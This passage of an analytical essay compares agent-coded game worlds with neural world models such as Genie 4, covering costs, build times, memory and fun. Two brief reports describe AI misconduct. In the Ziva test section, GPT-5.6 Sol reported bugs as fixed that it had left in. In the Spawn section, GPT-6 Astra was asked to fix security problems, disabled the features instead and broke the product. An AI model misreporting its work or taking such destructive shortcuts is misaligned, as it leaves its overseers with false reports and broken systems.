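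The gap comes partly from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while the index in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives more weight to the models people use most. Somebody who wants another Hobbiton of the same quality can pick the cheapest model that manages it, so Roodman and Bye's method is closer to Karpathy's case. But their tests consist of short problems with right answers. A two-hour build gives a weaker model many more chances to go wrong, and its scenery can't be checked against an answer key. A 13-fold fall each year is therefore probably too optimistic for game worlds, though a severalfold fall each year seems very likely if the trend continues.

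Prices may not keep falling this fast. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged this year while the cost of renting the chips that run the models rose. Phillips attributes the drop to cheap open-source models and to OpenAI and Anthropic competing for customers. Some of the discount may disappear when that competition ends. Some of it looks permanent, since Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its maker charges.

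Prices can also fall without reducing what people spend. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the average price that buyers actually paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models. People who order game worlds might likewise keep spending ten dollars and get a better scene, such as a Hobbiton with its windows attached.

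## From scene to game: what larger builds took

Karpathy's $10 paid for a scene to watch. A program contains a game world if the scene looks right from every angle, responds to the player and keeps track of what the player changes. In a playable Hobbiton, the player could walk behind Bag End and look up, and it would still look right. The door would open when pushed, and the wall beside it would let nobody through. If the player took one of Bilbo's spoons and came back an hour later, the spoon would still be gone.

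A game also needs a goal and some chance of failure, such as having to sneak the spoons out of the birthday party before anyone counts them. It has to be fun too, which is the hardest thing to get from a model.

Karpathy's build does none of this and is still a scene.

A playable village would also be much harder to check than an animation. An animation plays the same way each time, so one careful viewing shows nearly every fault. A village with ten doors, each open or shut, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and a fault may appear in only one of them.

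In the days around Karpathy's post, other people were trying more ambitious projects with Opus 5. Kobsik describes a Roman ballista with a full control panel, a submarine game and a kart racer that anyone can play on a website. As Kobsik points out, nobody controlled how many attempts these took. People also tend to post their best run, so the demos are evidence of what Opus 5 can do when a run goes well.

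### Infinite land is cheap

Pankaj Kumar had Opus 5 rebuild *Minecraft*, the game in which players dig up and stack blocks in an endless landscape. Hobbyists use this as an informal test, with only one prompt allowed. Kumar's version has an infinite world, 15 biomes (types of landscape, such as desert or jungle), and survival and creative modes. The program generates its own textures and sounds. Kobsik puts the build at 25 million tokens, or 25 times Karpathy's budget.

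An infinite world doesn't take more tokens than a small one, because a formula that gives the height of the ground ten steps from the start also gives it ten million steps away. The computer only has to work out the part near the player. The world can also take up little memory. If the player digs out 500 blocks, the program can store those 500 changes and recalculate everything else.

The two modes illustrate the difference between a game world and a game. In the original *Minecraft*, players in creative mode have unlimited blocks and can't starve, so they set their own goals. Survival mode makes them find food and fend off monsters. Kumar's clone offers both, though we can't tell from a list of features whether its survival mode is any good.

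Most of these savings wouldn't carry over to Hobbiton. Nearly everything in *Minecraft* fits on a grid of cubes, so a house can't end up half inside a hill by accident. The Shire's round doors don't fit that grid, and Bag End has to be in a particular place. A formula can add more grass and trees without extra code, but another hobbit with his own name, house and family quarrels takes more code.

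### A builder and a critic

新智元 traces the craze for Opus 5 games to a video by the AI investor Matt Shumer. The video shows *Claude-of-Duty*, a first-person shooter (the player sees through the character's eyes) in the style of *Call of Duty*. Shumer wrote that the game used no external assets, and he put the prompt and source code online.

The prompt is three paragraphs long and contains no plan for the code. It opens with a standard, a shooter as good as *Call of Duty*, with every frame at the level of a AAA game (the industry's label for its most expensive productions). It then instructs the main agent to split up the job, give each part to a sub-agent (another copy of the model with its own task) and keep looping. Finally, it adds a critic, a sub-agent that compares the work with the standard and sends it back if it falls short. This method is called Gauntlet Loop.

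The comparison with a real game is there because agents tend to stop too early. A model that has just written the code for a gun can easily accept the result as good enough, while a fresh copy that compares it with a picture of a better gun is less likely to. In *Loop Until a Critic Says It's Good*, Bayer recommends asking for a harsh critic because a plain request for a review works less well. Bayer also quotes a shooter prompt, apparently Shumer's, that tells the agent to "have a separate sub-agent check it visually".

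A critic judging a game from screenshots can object to the lighting or the shape of a rifle, but in WorldCoder-Bench such verdicts did not indicate whether a world worked. This kind of loop therefore probably improves how a game looks far more than how it plays.

Karpathy fixed the price and accepted whatever quality he got, whereas Shumer's Gauntlet Loop fixes the quality and leaves the price open, so the person who pays finds out the amount afterwards. *Claude-of-Duty* is the best-known build of the summer but one of the hardest to price, because neither Kobsik nor 新智元 gives a token count, a running time or a bill for the game itself.

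### Games for hundreds of dollars

新智元 reports costs for two other builds. Opus 5 made a 3D game from one prompt, using 690 million tokens at a cost of $423, and a road-cycling game took 1.2 billion tokens and cost $863. The article doesn't name the maker of either game or explain what a player does in the $423 one. These figures deserve less trust than Kumar's and Karpathy's because they rest on one very excited news story and aren't tied to a named person.

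The headline is generous in calling the $423 game a AAA title made in one night. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* notes that a modern AAA game can take hundreds of developers and years of work.

The article gives no price for its fullest game world. Somebody left Opus 5 running for a day on a version of *Fallout*, a series set in the ruins left by a nuclear war. The result is a single 2.3 MB file with a map to explore, landmarks, a working Pip-Boy (the wrist computer that players use as a menu) and characters with branching conversations. Those conversations depend on what the player has picked, so the build seems to respond to the player's choices and keep track of them, at least a little. Opus 5 was still working on it, with a system of underground shelters to come.

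新智元 ends by comparing one person, one sentence and a cup of coffee with months of work by a team of a hundred, but its own *Fallout* example ran for a whole day.

### What a token count hides

Karpathy's scene cost about $10 per million tokens. The $423 game cost $0.61 per million and the cycling game $0.72, apparently with the same model. The difference is probably due to cached input, the text an agent rereads at every step, which costs only $0.50 per million with Opus 5. At list price, no run can average less than that, and both games came close.

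A rough calculation gives the amount of new writing in the $423 game. Suppose that for every three tokens Opus 5 wrote, it stored five in the cache (its own text plus screenshots and error messages), as in the 60-step example used earlier for Hobbiton. If w is the number of tokens written, in millions, then

25w + 6.25(5w/3) + 0.50(690 − 8w/3) = 423, which gives w ≈ 2.3.

So the model wrote about 2.3 million tokens, and about 99% of the 690 million tokens were text it was rereading. The same method gives 7.7 million written tokens for the cycling game.

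| Build | Tokens reported | Cost reported | Cost per million tokens | Tokens written (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbiton | 1 million (budget) | $10 | $10.00 | 150,000 to 250,000 |
| *Minecraft* clone | 25 million | none | unknown | unknown |
| Unnamed 3D game | 690 million | $423 | $0.61 | 2.3 million |
| Cycling game | 1.2 billion | $863 | $0.72 | 7.7 million |

The $423 game used 690 times as many tokens as Hobbiton, but it cost only 42 times as much and involved perhaps 9 to 15 times as much writing. Karpathy's count of a million tokens probably left out rereading, so the two counts measure different things. The cycling game used 1.7 times as many tokens as the $423 game but, by this estimate, involved more than three times as much writing.

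Kumar's 25 million tokens could therefore have cost anywhere between $12.50, if nearly all of them were spent on rereading, and $250, at Karpathy's rate. The low end is more likely because agents reread so much.

A measured run supports the estimate. In *Godot Benchmark 2* (2026), a test by Ziva, which makes AI tools for the Godot game engine, Opus 5 built a game in 56 minutes at a list price of $65.64, with 99% of its input coming from the cache. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5's normal speed as 52.8 tokens a second, so one copy can write at most 177,000 tokens in that time, at a price of $4.44. Unless Ziva's run used several copies or the faster, more expensive mode, more than 90% of the price was for something other than writing tokens.

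Rereading also makes the cost of a job grow faster than its length. If the earlier 60-step example runs for 120 steps, the conversation grows twice as long and the model rereads it twice as often, so that part of the bill quadruples, from $3.75 to $15. The total rises from about $9 to about $26. Opus 5 can take in at most a million tokens at once, so at some point the software has to shorten the conversation or start a new one. Sub-agents help because each one starts with a short conversation. Splitting the work into two separate 60-step jobs would cost about $18, but the sub-agent building the door may not have a record of what the one building the hill has done.

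The bill, or preferably the number of tokens the model wrote, is a better measure of how much work went into a generated game than the total token count. Headline totals of hundreds of millions of tokens come mostly from the model rereading its own code.

### A bigger program and a much bigger bill

Code length is not a much better guide. Karpathy's map of the United States has 45,000 lines of code, but it has no rival nations, turns or way to win, unlike the strategy game *Civilization*, to which IBTimes UK compared it.

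Its price was probably modest. If one copy of Opus 5.5 wrote for the full seven hours at Opus 5's speed, it produced about 1.3 million tokens, which would cost about $27 at Opus 5.5's list price. Rereading would add to that cost. The finished code alone would account for 450,000 to 540,000 tokens, at the 10 to 12 tokens a line assumed for Hobbiton.

Spawn is a much larger build, an online world that many players share and can change by talking to a character called Savi, an AI agent. In a few minutes on a phone, Willison (2026) asked for a castle and then a dragon, and flew the dragon around the castle. In one of the published screenshots, the user asked for a smaller dragon and Savi shrank it to the size of a pony.

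Jacob Sansbury, whose company makes Spawn, wrote that a swarm of agents running on Claude Fable develops the product by itself and uses more than $3 million of tokens a month. Sansbury put this at 30 times the payroll, which implies a payroll of around $100,000 a month. The token bill comes to more than $4,000 an hour, which would pay for about 400 scenes like Karpathy's $10 one.

The $3 million pays for maintaining a whole service, so it isn't the price of a single world. About 60% of the agents' work starts from an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request. Savi files bug reports too, and a fix often reaches the player within the hour. The company treats an hour without a new release as its most serious kind of emergency, and it can undo a bad change in 30 seconds.

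A Hobbiton that one person plays for a day and then discards needs none of this work, which is a large part of why Karpathy's "ephemeral" version is cheap. A world that stays open has running costs because players keep finding new ways to break it and because they change it themselves.

Spawn also suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal for a build this large. Sansbury found that Fable 5 was the first model that could run the product with so little supervision, and that Opus 5.5 couldn't quite do it. When the company asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems from a security review, Astra turned off the insecure features, and everything stopped working.

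### Fun is the hard part

A model will usually add game features if somebody asks for them. Raccoon Heist, which Willison had Fable 5 build in early August, has many. The player is a raccoon who steals doughnuts, coins and jewels from gardens at night and carries them back to a dumpster. The loot piles up on the raccoon's back and slows it down. A seagull dives at unclaimed loot, a slice of pizza gives a burst of speed, and from the third night a dog tracks the raccoon by smell. Fable 5 also wrote automated tests for the pickups, the captures and the change from one night to the next.

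Willison's verdict was "it's not a good game". It is far too easy. Each night lasts a fixed time, so a player who has collected everything has to wait for dawn. Willison gave the model an idea about a team of thieves, but the other two raccoons only sit by the dumpster as decoration.

Fable 5's tests only checked that things worked, so they could not have caught this. A script could have recorded how long the player had nothing left to steal, and five idle minutes would have been obvious. But someone would think to measure that only after spotting the design problem.

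Willison's prompt had told the model to make the game fun and "a little surprising", but asking wasn't enough. Two days later, GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultra setting made a much better game from the same prompt. The player has to rescue two fellow raccoons from a museum, because stealing the Golden Sardine requires standing on top of them. When first writing about the raccoons, Willison had concluded that designing fun games "remains a uniquely human trait".

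That conclusion lasted less than three months. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes four new browser games that came out of a few weeks of vibe coding and were a pleasure to play. Willison gives most of the credit to Claude Opus 5.5.

The smallest of them is Tree Appreciator, in which the player looks for differences between two trees, perhaps a bird on one branch or a mushroom that only one tree has. The idea suits procedural generation well. A program can grow two identical trees by running the same formula from the same starting number, called a seed, and then change three small things in one of them. Because the program makes the changes, it can always check the player's answers, and it can generate new puzzles indefinitely. Finished trees go into a collection called a herbarium.

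Willison asked for a game that was "both fun and beautiful" and didn't need a second prompt. Opus 5.5 ran for 3 hours and 7 minutes at its highest setting (Willison, 2026). At Opus 5's speed, a single copy could write about 590,000 tokens in that time, which would cost roughly $12 at Opus 5.5's list price. So the price of Karpathy's scene may now buy a small finished game, at least when the idea is as neat as this one.

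Battle Drones is a strategy game like *Command & Conquer*, in which players all build and command their forces at the same time instead of taking turns. Willison made it enjoyable by telling Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun", and was somewhat embarrassed that this worked. Two people in the same room can also play against each other on separate devices, which keep their copies of the game in sync by exchanging sounds.

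The other two are Emberwick and Pumpkin Farmer. Emberwick began as a test of a game engine for a fantasy village, seen from above at an angle. The player walks around with a few companions, and when they enter a building, the wall nearest the viewer turns transparent so the inside stays visible. It is the closest of all the builds here to a playable Hobbiton. Willison's screenshots of the first version show a tavern with a fireplace, a barkeep and a cat in an armchair. That version came from a two-paragraph prompt.

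Both the model and the way of working changed between August and October. Willison lists 3D modelling, music and game design as the areas where Opus 5.5 has improved. Raccoon Heist was made in a single run with an instruction not to ask questions, while Battle Drones went through several versions as a person played it and asked for more. Tree Appreciator is a better comparison because it also came from a single prompt, though a spot-the-difference puzzle needs much less balancing than a heist with guards and a dog. Giving the raccoon prompt to Opus 5.5 would be a cleaner test of the model's improvement.

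Willison's date for the turning point is also debatable. In July, Ziva asked Opus 5 and two OpenAI models to make a 3D game in the style of *Vampire Survivors*, where the player keeps moving to stay ahead of a growing swarm of monsters. The tester called Opus 5's version "genuinely pretty fun to play". GPT-5.6 Sol made a rough but playable game for $9.79. In GPT-5.6 Terra's version, which cost $2.27, the player's attacks never hit anything, so every game ended in death.

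Looking at the game while it ran seems to have made much of the difference. Opus 5 looked at the screen in 11 of its 16 test runs, and one image showed that the game had slowed to one frame per second. Sol reacted to the screen in only one of 12 tests and left in bugs that it had reported as fixed. Terra ran six tests and did not use what they showed.

But Opus 5 had plenty of help with that game. ChatGPT had written a detailed design, artists had made the characters and the forest, and the genre was already popular. The model had much less to invent than if it had been told to "make it fun." Ziva's tester still recommended Sol to people who want to stay involved, because an hour and $65 for each new version is a lot when a designer is trying things out.

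Most of the evidence on fun comes from one or two people, and people tend to judge generously what they have just made. This matters less for Karpathy's forecast than it would for a studio that has to please thousands of strangers, because a world made for one person only has to please that person. Willison also met several people at a conference in late October who were having the same experience with their own games. It seems that a good model can now make a small game that its owner enjoys. GPT-6 Astra was a little behind Opus 5.5 at this in Willison's informal comparison, which suggests that the ability is new and that not every leading model has it.

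None of the four games is anywhere near the size of *Grand Theft Auto*. A puzzle with two trees can be fun just because it looks good, but an open-city game has to stay interesting for dozens of hours, and nobody has shown a model building such a game on its own.

### Are these games only remakes?

Axios argues that current models can really only remake games that already exist, and that making an original one takes many expensive rounds of prompting. The summer's games seem to support this. Besides the *Minecraft* clones and *Claude-of-Duty*, people made a "Modern Claudefare", a Spider-Man demo, games in the style of *Animal Crossing*, and 3D versions of *Pokémon* and *Super Mario*.

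But most of these people had asked for remakes. *Minecraft* is a handy test because everybody knows what it should look like, and the Gauntlet Loop's critic needs a real game to compare against. A list of clones therefore reflects the prompts more than the models.

The reason Axios gives is also doubtful. It suggests that models build their levels from past data such as YouTube clips of old games. Opus 5 accepts text and images, but Karpathy complained that it couldn't watch video. A model is more likely to have learned about old games from guides, reviews and source code, since these are text. Models may still depend on past data.

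Raccoon Heist is better evidence for the objection than any of the clones, because Willison didn't ask for a copy of an existing game and Fable 5 still used very familiar parts. The player collects things, avoids guards and returns to base. The team, which was the most promising part of the premise, ended up as scenery.

OpenAI's developer gallery of AI-built projects, however, includes some less familiar ideas. In one game, players make constellations from a limited deck of named stars. In another, they fight in a dungeon where the water reacts and changes the combat. A third is about delivering coffee on a very small round planet. OpenAI picked these to advertise its product, and people may well have supplied the ideas and a good deal of direction. Still, the games show that models can build a game without a famous original to follow.

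Willison's October games fall somewhere in between. Spot-the-difference puzzles are older than computers, and Battle Drones openly follows *Command & Conquer*, but a strategy game in which two phones communicate by sound is new to most people. Willison thinks it has become easy to build a game that plays well, and that the hard part is now finding new and delightful ideas. In these examples, the person still supplied most of the idea. Willison, for instance, got the idea of appreciating trees on a drive through the woods.

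But copying also saves design work. A studio designer may spend months finding out how fast the monsters should come and how much damage a sword should do. A model that copies a popular game gets roughly the right answers without that work. This may be why Ziva's monster game was fun in July while the raccoons, a week or so later, were not.

Karpathy's idea, "GTA Hobbiton", needs little originality because it puts a famous book into a famous kind of game. The difficulty comes where the book and the game don't fit together. In *Grand Theft Auto*, police cars and helicopters soon chase a player who steals a car. Tolkien's Shire has a dozen constables for everyday business, and they spend most of their time on stray animals. A player who steals a pony there still needs someone to run from, and the designer has to invent that chase because neither the book nor the game has a model for it.

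## On demand: built in hours or generated while you play

"On demand" can mean three very different waits. A customer can order a world and come back for it later, wait a few minutes while the computer builds it, or start playing almost at once while the computer keeps generating the world.

Karpathy's scene, which took two hours, was on demand only in the sense that it was made to order. The same is true of Tree Appreciator, on which Opus 5.5 spent three hours, and Ziva's monster game, on which Opus 5 spent 56 minutes.

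Players already wait this long for downloads. Big commercial games are often 100 gigabytes, which takes a little over two hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. But people who download a game have usually read the reviews, whereas someone who orders a private Hobbiton can wait two hours and get a scene with floating windows. Every correction then means another wait. A free four-hour evening fits two attempts at two hours each, or 24 at ten minutes each, so a shorter wait would also improve the final result.

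### Making code worlds faster

The simplest way to cut the wait is to pay more. Anthropic also sells its fast mode for Opus 5.5, again at double the token price. But this shortens only the time the model spends writing. By the earlier estimate, Opus 5 spent about 41 minutes on screenshots and reading, and even a model that wrote instantly would still need that time.

Several agents can also share the work. Suppose one agent needs 20 minutes to plan the village and to fit the parts together at the end, and the other 100 minutes of work divide evenly. With n agents, the build takes

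20 + 100/n minutes,

which is 40 minutes for five agents and 30 for ten. A hundred agents would still need 21. The bill needn't rise much, because the agents write the same code between them, though each of them has to read the plan.

That plan has to be exact, because the agent that makes Bilbo's door needs the shape of the hill before it starts, and the agent that makes the hill can't change the slope afterwards.

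Writing out the finished Hobbiton takes only about 20 of the 120 minutes, and five copies of the model working in parallel in fast mode could do it in a minute and a half. The rest of the time went on reasoning, checking and rewriting, so a model that made fewer mistakes would probably save the most time.

Reusable parts would reduce all of this. A service could keep a stock of tested code for walking, opening doors and saving progress, along with a few hundred houses and trees. If the stock covered four fifths of Hobbiton, the language model would only have to write about 12,000 tokens, which takes less than four minutes. Language models can now also use other tools to generate new parts. According to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026), customers on the company's higher-priced plans have been able to generate 3D models from text or images inside ChatGPT or Claude since 18 November.

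Spawn, the shared online world, already works a little like this. Willison added a castle and a dragon there in a few minutes, because the land, the controls and the flying player already existed. People will wait that long, so this counts as on demand, but only for additions to an existing world. A drawback of using a common stock is that everyone's village has the same trees.

### Building the next room during play

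A game can also hide the wait by building the next area while the player is still in the current one. Matt Shumer, who made *Claude-of-Duty*, also made a school game that generates itself during play.

In a hypothetical game set in a school, the player spends five minutes in each room, and an agent needs four minutes to build one. After a four-minute wait for the first room, the game can continue without a pause as long as the agent correctly guesses which door the player will take next. If a classroom has three doors and the agent guesses wrong, the player has to wait another four minutes.

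Three agents could build all three rooms at once. At a dollar a room, an hour of play would cost $36 instead of $12. The player may come back and use the extra rooms, but most of them will go unused in a world that somebody plays once and throws away.

A school suits this method well. Its walls and corridors hide the unfinished parts, and a timetable can send the player to the gym at ten o'clock, so the program can build the gym next. The Shire is harder because the player can see Bag End across the valley from the top of a hill and walk straight towards it. The program needs at least a rough version of everything in view and has to add the detail before the player gets there.

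The story is a bigger problem than the scenery. If the player finds a key in the classroom, a later room needs a lock for it, so the program has to give the agent building that room a record of what has happened. A person or a model also has to plan the plot before the rooms exist. Models were already weak at linking one action to a later one in the Unreal worlds that Lin and colleagues tested, even though those worlds were finished before anyone walked around in them. A room built four minutes ahead of the player also gets hardly any testing.

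### How a neural world model makes a frame

A neural world model predicts how a picture changes after an action, with no build stage and no game code. Engineers train it to do this on large amounts of video. Jack Parker-Holder and Diego Rivas of Google's Genie team describe the idea in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* as pressing a button, such as left, right or forward, and getting back a changed world.

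During play, the model repeats a short loop:

1. The player describes a world or supplies a picture, and the model makes the opening frame.
2. The player presses a key, for example to walk forward.
3. The model takes in the key press and the recent frames, and works out the next frame.
4. The new frame joins the recent ones, the oldest drops out, and the model is ready for the next key press.

At 24 frames per second, the model has to complete the last two steps in about 42 milliseconds on average. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) compares the design to that of a language model, which generates each word based on the words before it.

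A neural world model generates pictures of a hill without defining the hill's centre or radius. In Karpathy's scene, Bilbo's door gets bigger as the camera approaches because the program divides by the distance. In a neural world model, the door gets bigger because things in the training videos got bigger when the camera moved towards them. Learning from video works just as well for silk in the wind or a crowd at a station, which are very hard to describe in code.

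It also explains why things can change in these models when the player looks away. If the player turns away from a door for long enough, none of the recent frames in the model's input will show it. When the player turns back, the model generates something plausible, which may be a hedge where the door was.

In early models, things disappeared almost as soon as the player looked away. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, describes Oasis, a *Minecraft* clone by the companies Decart and Etched in which looking straight up at the sky was enough to produce a completely new world. Microsoft's playable version of *Quake II*, from April 2025, kept only the last 0.9 seconds of play. Genie 3 extended this to about a minute, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. But the blogger vdsabev, in *Storytelling with AI World Models*, mentions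 a demo in which a mountain ledge still disappeared when the player's back was turned.

Errors can also build up, because each new frame depends on earlier ones. If Bilbo's waistcoat comes out slightly too green in one frame, the next frame starts from the greener waistcoat.

### Genie 4 and its rivals

Google's AI lab, DeepMind, announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. It is Google's first world model of this kind to generate sound as well, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (*Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar, 2026), and developers got access a day later (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, Google, 2026).

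The fullest set of figures for developers is in 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese report based on Google's documents and two other news sites. The table compares these figures with those for the earlier versions.

| Version | Picture | Longest session | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, August 2025 | 720p, 24 frames per second, silent | a few minutes | not on sale |
| Genie 3 for subscribers, January 2026 | as above | 60 seconds | part of AI Ultra |
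| Genie 3 for subscribers, November 2026 | as above | 3 minutes | part of AI Ultra |
| Genie 4 for developers, November 2026 | 720p, 24 frames per second, stereo sound | 2 minutes | $6.05 per minute |

The resolution and frame rate haven't changed in 15 months. Google has mainly improved the sound, the realism and how well players can control the world through text. A player can type an instruction during the session, such as changing the weather, and see the result in one or two seconds.

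凤凰网 reports a hard cap of 120 seconds for Genie 4, while Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts continuous interaction at "around a minute". The two figures are roughly compatible because, according to 凤凰网, Google tells developers in its documents that the picture is most consistent for the first 45 to 90 seconds, so the world starts to drift somewhat before the session ends. Google DeepMind adds that the drift gets worse after several complicated text edits, or when the player moves around a lot, as most players do.

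When the session ends, the world is gone. The player can't save it or go back in.

The controls are slow for a game. Over a good connection, the picture responds 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after a key press, or five to twelve frames. Even the shorter delay makes a jump feel wrong. Google runs the developer version only from data centres in the United States, and play becomes jerky if a signal takes more than 0.15 seconds to get there and back. Play is therefore probably uncomfortable in much of Asia.

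The highest Genie 4 tier listed also allows developers only ten sessions at a time and 1,000 requests a day, so only ten people could play a published game at once. Billing continues after a player closes the browser tab unless the developer's program ends the session, though the two-minute cap should limit the charge to about $12.

Genie's rivals are harder to compare because they publish different figures at different times. Runway's GWM-1, from December 2025, matched Genie 3's resolution of 720p and its rate of 24 frames per second. Odyssey, a start-up that streams rougher worlds, said in May 2025 that its computing cost one to two dollars per user per hour.

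### Why an hour of Genie costs $363

Google charges for Genie 4 by the token, like a language model. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, and a million tokens of video cost $17.50. An hour of play would therefore cost

240 × 24 × 3,600 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 ≈ $363,

spread over at least 30 separate sessions. Genie 4 produces more than 100 times as many tokens per second as Opus 5. Karpathy's budget of a million tokens would last it just under three minutes, if a session could run that long.

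Subscribers pay much less if they play regularly. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) gives the starting price of AI Ultra as about $99.99 a month. At the developer price, that would buy 16 and a half minutes. A subscriber who plays nine two-minute sessions a month, or 18 minutes, already pays less than the developer price.

The developer price may be well above Google's costs. In January, Google said it limited sessions to 60 seconds because each one takes up its own chip, according to Particle News' *Google launches Project Genie, an experimental tool for AI-built interactive worlds*. A modern AI chip usually rents for a few dollars an hour, so even $100 an hour would cover many of them. Genie 4 may need several chips per player, and it also runs Google's Gemini language models in the background. Or Google may have set a high price to limit demand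 while chips are scarce.

Either way, the price is likely to fall. If it fell 13-fold a year, the average that Roodman and Bye found for language models, an hour would cost about $28 in November 2027 and a little over $2 in November 2028. The price record for world models is too short to tell whether their prices will fall that fast.

### The two routes side by side

A code world has a one-time cost, while a neural world costs money for every second that somebody plays. Where possible, the table uses Karpathy's Hobbiton as the example of the code route. That scene isn't playable, so the rows on controls and memory describe what an ordinary browser program can do.

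| | World written as code | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the start | about two hours | the time to make the first picture |
| First hour | about $10 | about $363 |
| Second hour | almost nothing | about $363 |
| Response to a key | about 0.02 to 0.03 seconds | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
| Memory of events | as long as the program stores them | best for 45 to 90 seconds |
| Changing the world | edit the code, usually minutes | type a sentence, 1 to 2 seconds |
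| Sharing | send a file or a link | send a video or the prompt |
| Looks | blocky and simplified | close to filmed video |

Ten dollars buys 99 seconds of Genie 4. Ziva's monster game cost $65.64, the price of 11 minutes, and the unnamed $423 game cost as much as 70 minutes. If a thousand people each spent two minutes in a Hobbiton generated by Genie 4, the total would be about $12,100, while Karpathy's scene would still cost $10 for all of them.

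This comparison is a little unfair to Genie, because Karpathy was thinking of worlds that people throw away. A $10 world that somebody plays for only 20 minutes costs $30 an hour, which is still about a twelfth as much as Genie 4. But for a single minute of play, Genie 4 costs $6.05 instead of $10 and needs no two-hour wait.

The two routes differ more in memory than in price, and falling chip costs won't remove that difference. When a player steals one of Bilbo's spoons, a code world has to store only that one fact. A neural world has no record of the theft except the frames that show an empty place on the table. A longer memory helps, but the model still has to keep many frames to preserve one fact.

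Goals and challenges depend on facts like this. A game about collecting 12 spoons needs a reliable count. Genie 4 can draw a counter in the corner of the screen, but it may not store an actual count. Lettering often comes out clearly only if the opening description includes it, so the notice on Bilbo's gate is more likely to be readable if its words are in the prompt.

If you share a code world's file, the recipient gets the same world, faults included. With Genie, the recipient can watch a recording, or start from the same prompt and get a different village.

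### The best case for each

If "on demand" means that a world takes shape during play, Genie 4 comes closest, and it is at its best when the user changes the scene partway through. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) describes a test in which a mouse in a suit attends a Victorian tea. The user typed that the mouse grew wings, and it flew up and landed on a coffee cup while porcupines the user had typed in a moment earlier walked past behind it. In a code world, an agent would have to write the wings, the flight and the landing, and then check that the mouse didn't end up inside the cup.

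Parker-Holder and Rivas, who work on Genie, are more interested in training robots and simulating disasters than in games. For a robot learning to pick up a cup, one minute is plenty, and it doesn't matter whether the cup is still there tomorrow. heise online's headline compares today's world models to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. By this argument, the short sessions are an early stage of a technology that will improve with more computing power, as language models did. The argument is reasonable, given that memory went from about a second to about a minute in a short time.

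vdsabev suggests a use in games that avoids the memory problem altogether. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, one player, the Dungeon Master, narrates the story and applies the rules while the others decide what their characters do. A world model could listen in and show the landscape or the monster's lair as the group plays. The people at the table already keep track of who has the key and who is dead, so the picture only has to last for one scene.

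The case for code is that developers can edit and reuse it after the world is built. Kobsik points out that Genie 3 leaves only a stream of video, with nothing to edit or reuse. A fault in code also stays the same until somebody fixes it. Once somebody finds a floating window and moves it two metres to the left, the fault is gone for good. In a neural world, the number of floating windows may change from one session to the next.

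Code can also run without an internet connection or continued support from a company. If Google switched Genie off, every world made with it would stop running, but Karpathy's Hobbiton should keep working in any browser that still supports its version of Three.js.

### Mixing the two

Google has already added some planning to Genie 4. Gemini Omni supplies knowledge of how real things look and behave, and a faster model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plans events while the world is running. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a stove that catches fire. Smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should come on, and the people in the kitchen should react. A model that only predicts the next frame can easily get that order wrong, while a language model can write it as a list. Such a list could in principle also record that Bilbo's spoon is missing, but Genie 4 would still have to draw the table correctly every time.

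In the opposite mix, an ordinary program would keep track of the spoons, doors and hobbits and draw a blocky version of the Shire, and a neural model would turn each frame into a realistic one. This would solve the memory problem for objects, but details the neural model adds, such as the grain of a door, might still change between visits. The neural model would also need computing power for every second of play.

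World Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, avoids that running cost. Its product Marble turns an image into a 3D world made of Gaussian splats, which are soft, partly transparent blobs of colour, each with its own position, size and direction. Millions of them can look like a photograph that the viewer can walk into. Marble does the heavy computation once. The player's own browser then draws the splats from any angle, and the street stays where it is when the player turns around.

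World Labs' *'The Shadow of the Czar'* (2025) describes a detective game that the artist and developer James C. Kane made with Marble in six weeks. Kane edited old film stills, fed them to Marble and joined the results into a black-and-white city about half a kilometre across. Ordinary Three.js code handles the rest, including the dialogue choices, the props and a magic device that changes how the player sees the world.

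Six weeks is far longer than two hours, but Kane's game has a script, a voice for every character, filmed actors, music and a finale in which the player draws runes. Marble sped up the scenery, while Kane still had to write, record, animate and mix nearly everything else. He also had to build the system that tracks the player's progress, because Three.js isn't a game engine. Today's agents could probably write much of that code, which was harder to delegate in 2025.

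Kane also had to deal with loading times. The game first loads only what the opening shot needs and fetches the rest in the background. It divides the city into eight zones, which it loads and unloads as the player moves. This is similar to building a school one room ahead of the player, except that Kane's zones already exist and only need to be downloaded. Splats can shorten the download. He turned a train with 4.5 million polygons into a file of about one megabyte.

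The weak point of splat worlds is that they are hard to change. In a house made of code, an agent can edit the line that defines the door. In a splat world, the door is a patch of blobs much like those of the wall around it, so a door that opens usually has to be a separate object. Kane complained of "a lot of fumbling to edit or stitch assets seamlessly". World Labs published that remark in an article promoting its own product, so the problem was presumably a real nuisance.

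Kane wants to continue the story in episodes of 15 to 30 minutes. A half-hour episode would cost about $181 per player at Genie 4's developer price, whereas *The Shadow of the Czar* runs on the player's own machine.

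## Custom: a world fitted to one person and drawn from a book

A world is custom to one person only if something they asked for, or did while playing, changes it in a way they notice and care about. One test is to swap two customers' worlds. If neither customer minds, the worlds weren't custom, even if they look very different.

Karpathy's Hobbiton fails that test. He sent Tolkien's 31-word opening sentence, and any other fan could have sent it too and been just as happy with the result.

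Custom worlds differ from random variety, though the two are easy to confuse. Since *Rogue* in 1980, games have used code to lay out new levels for each session, but the layout depends on a random number and not on the player.

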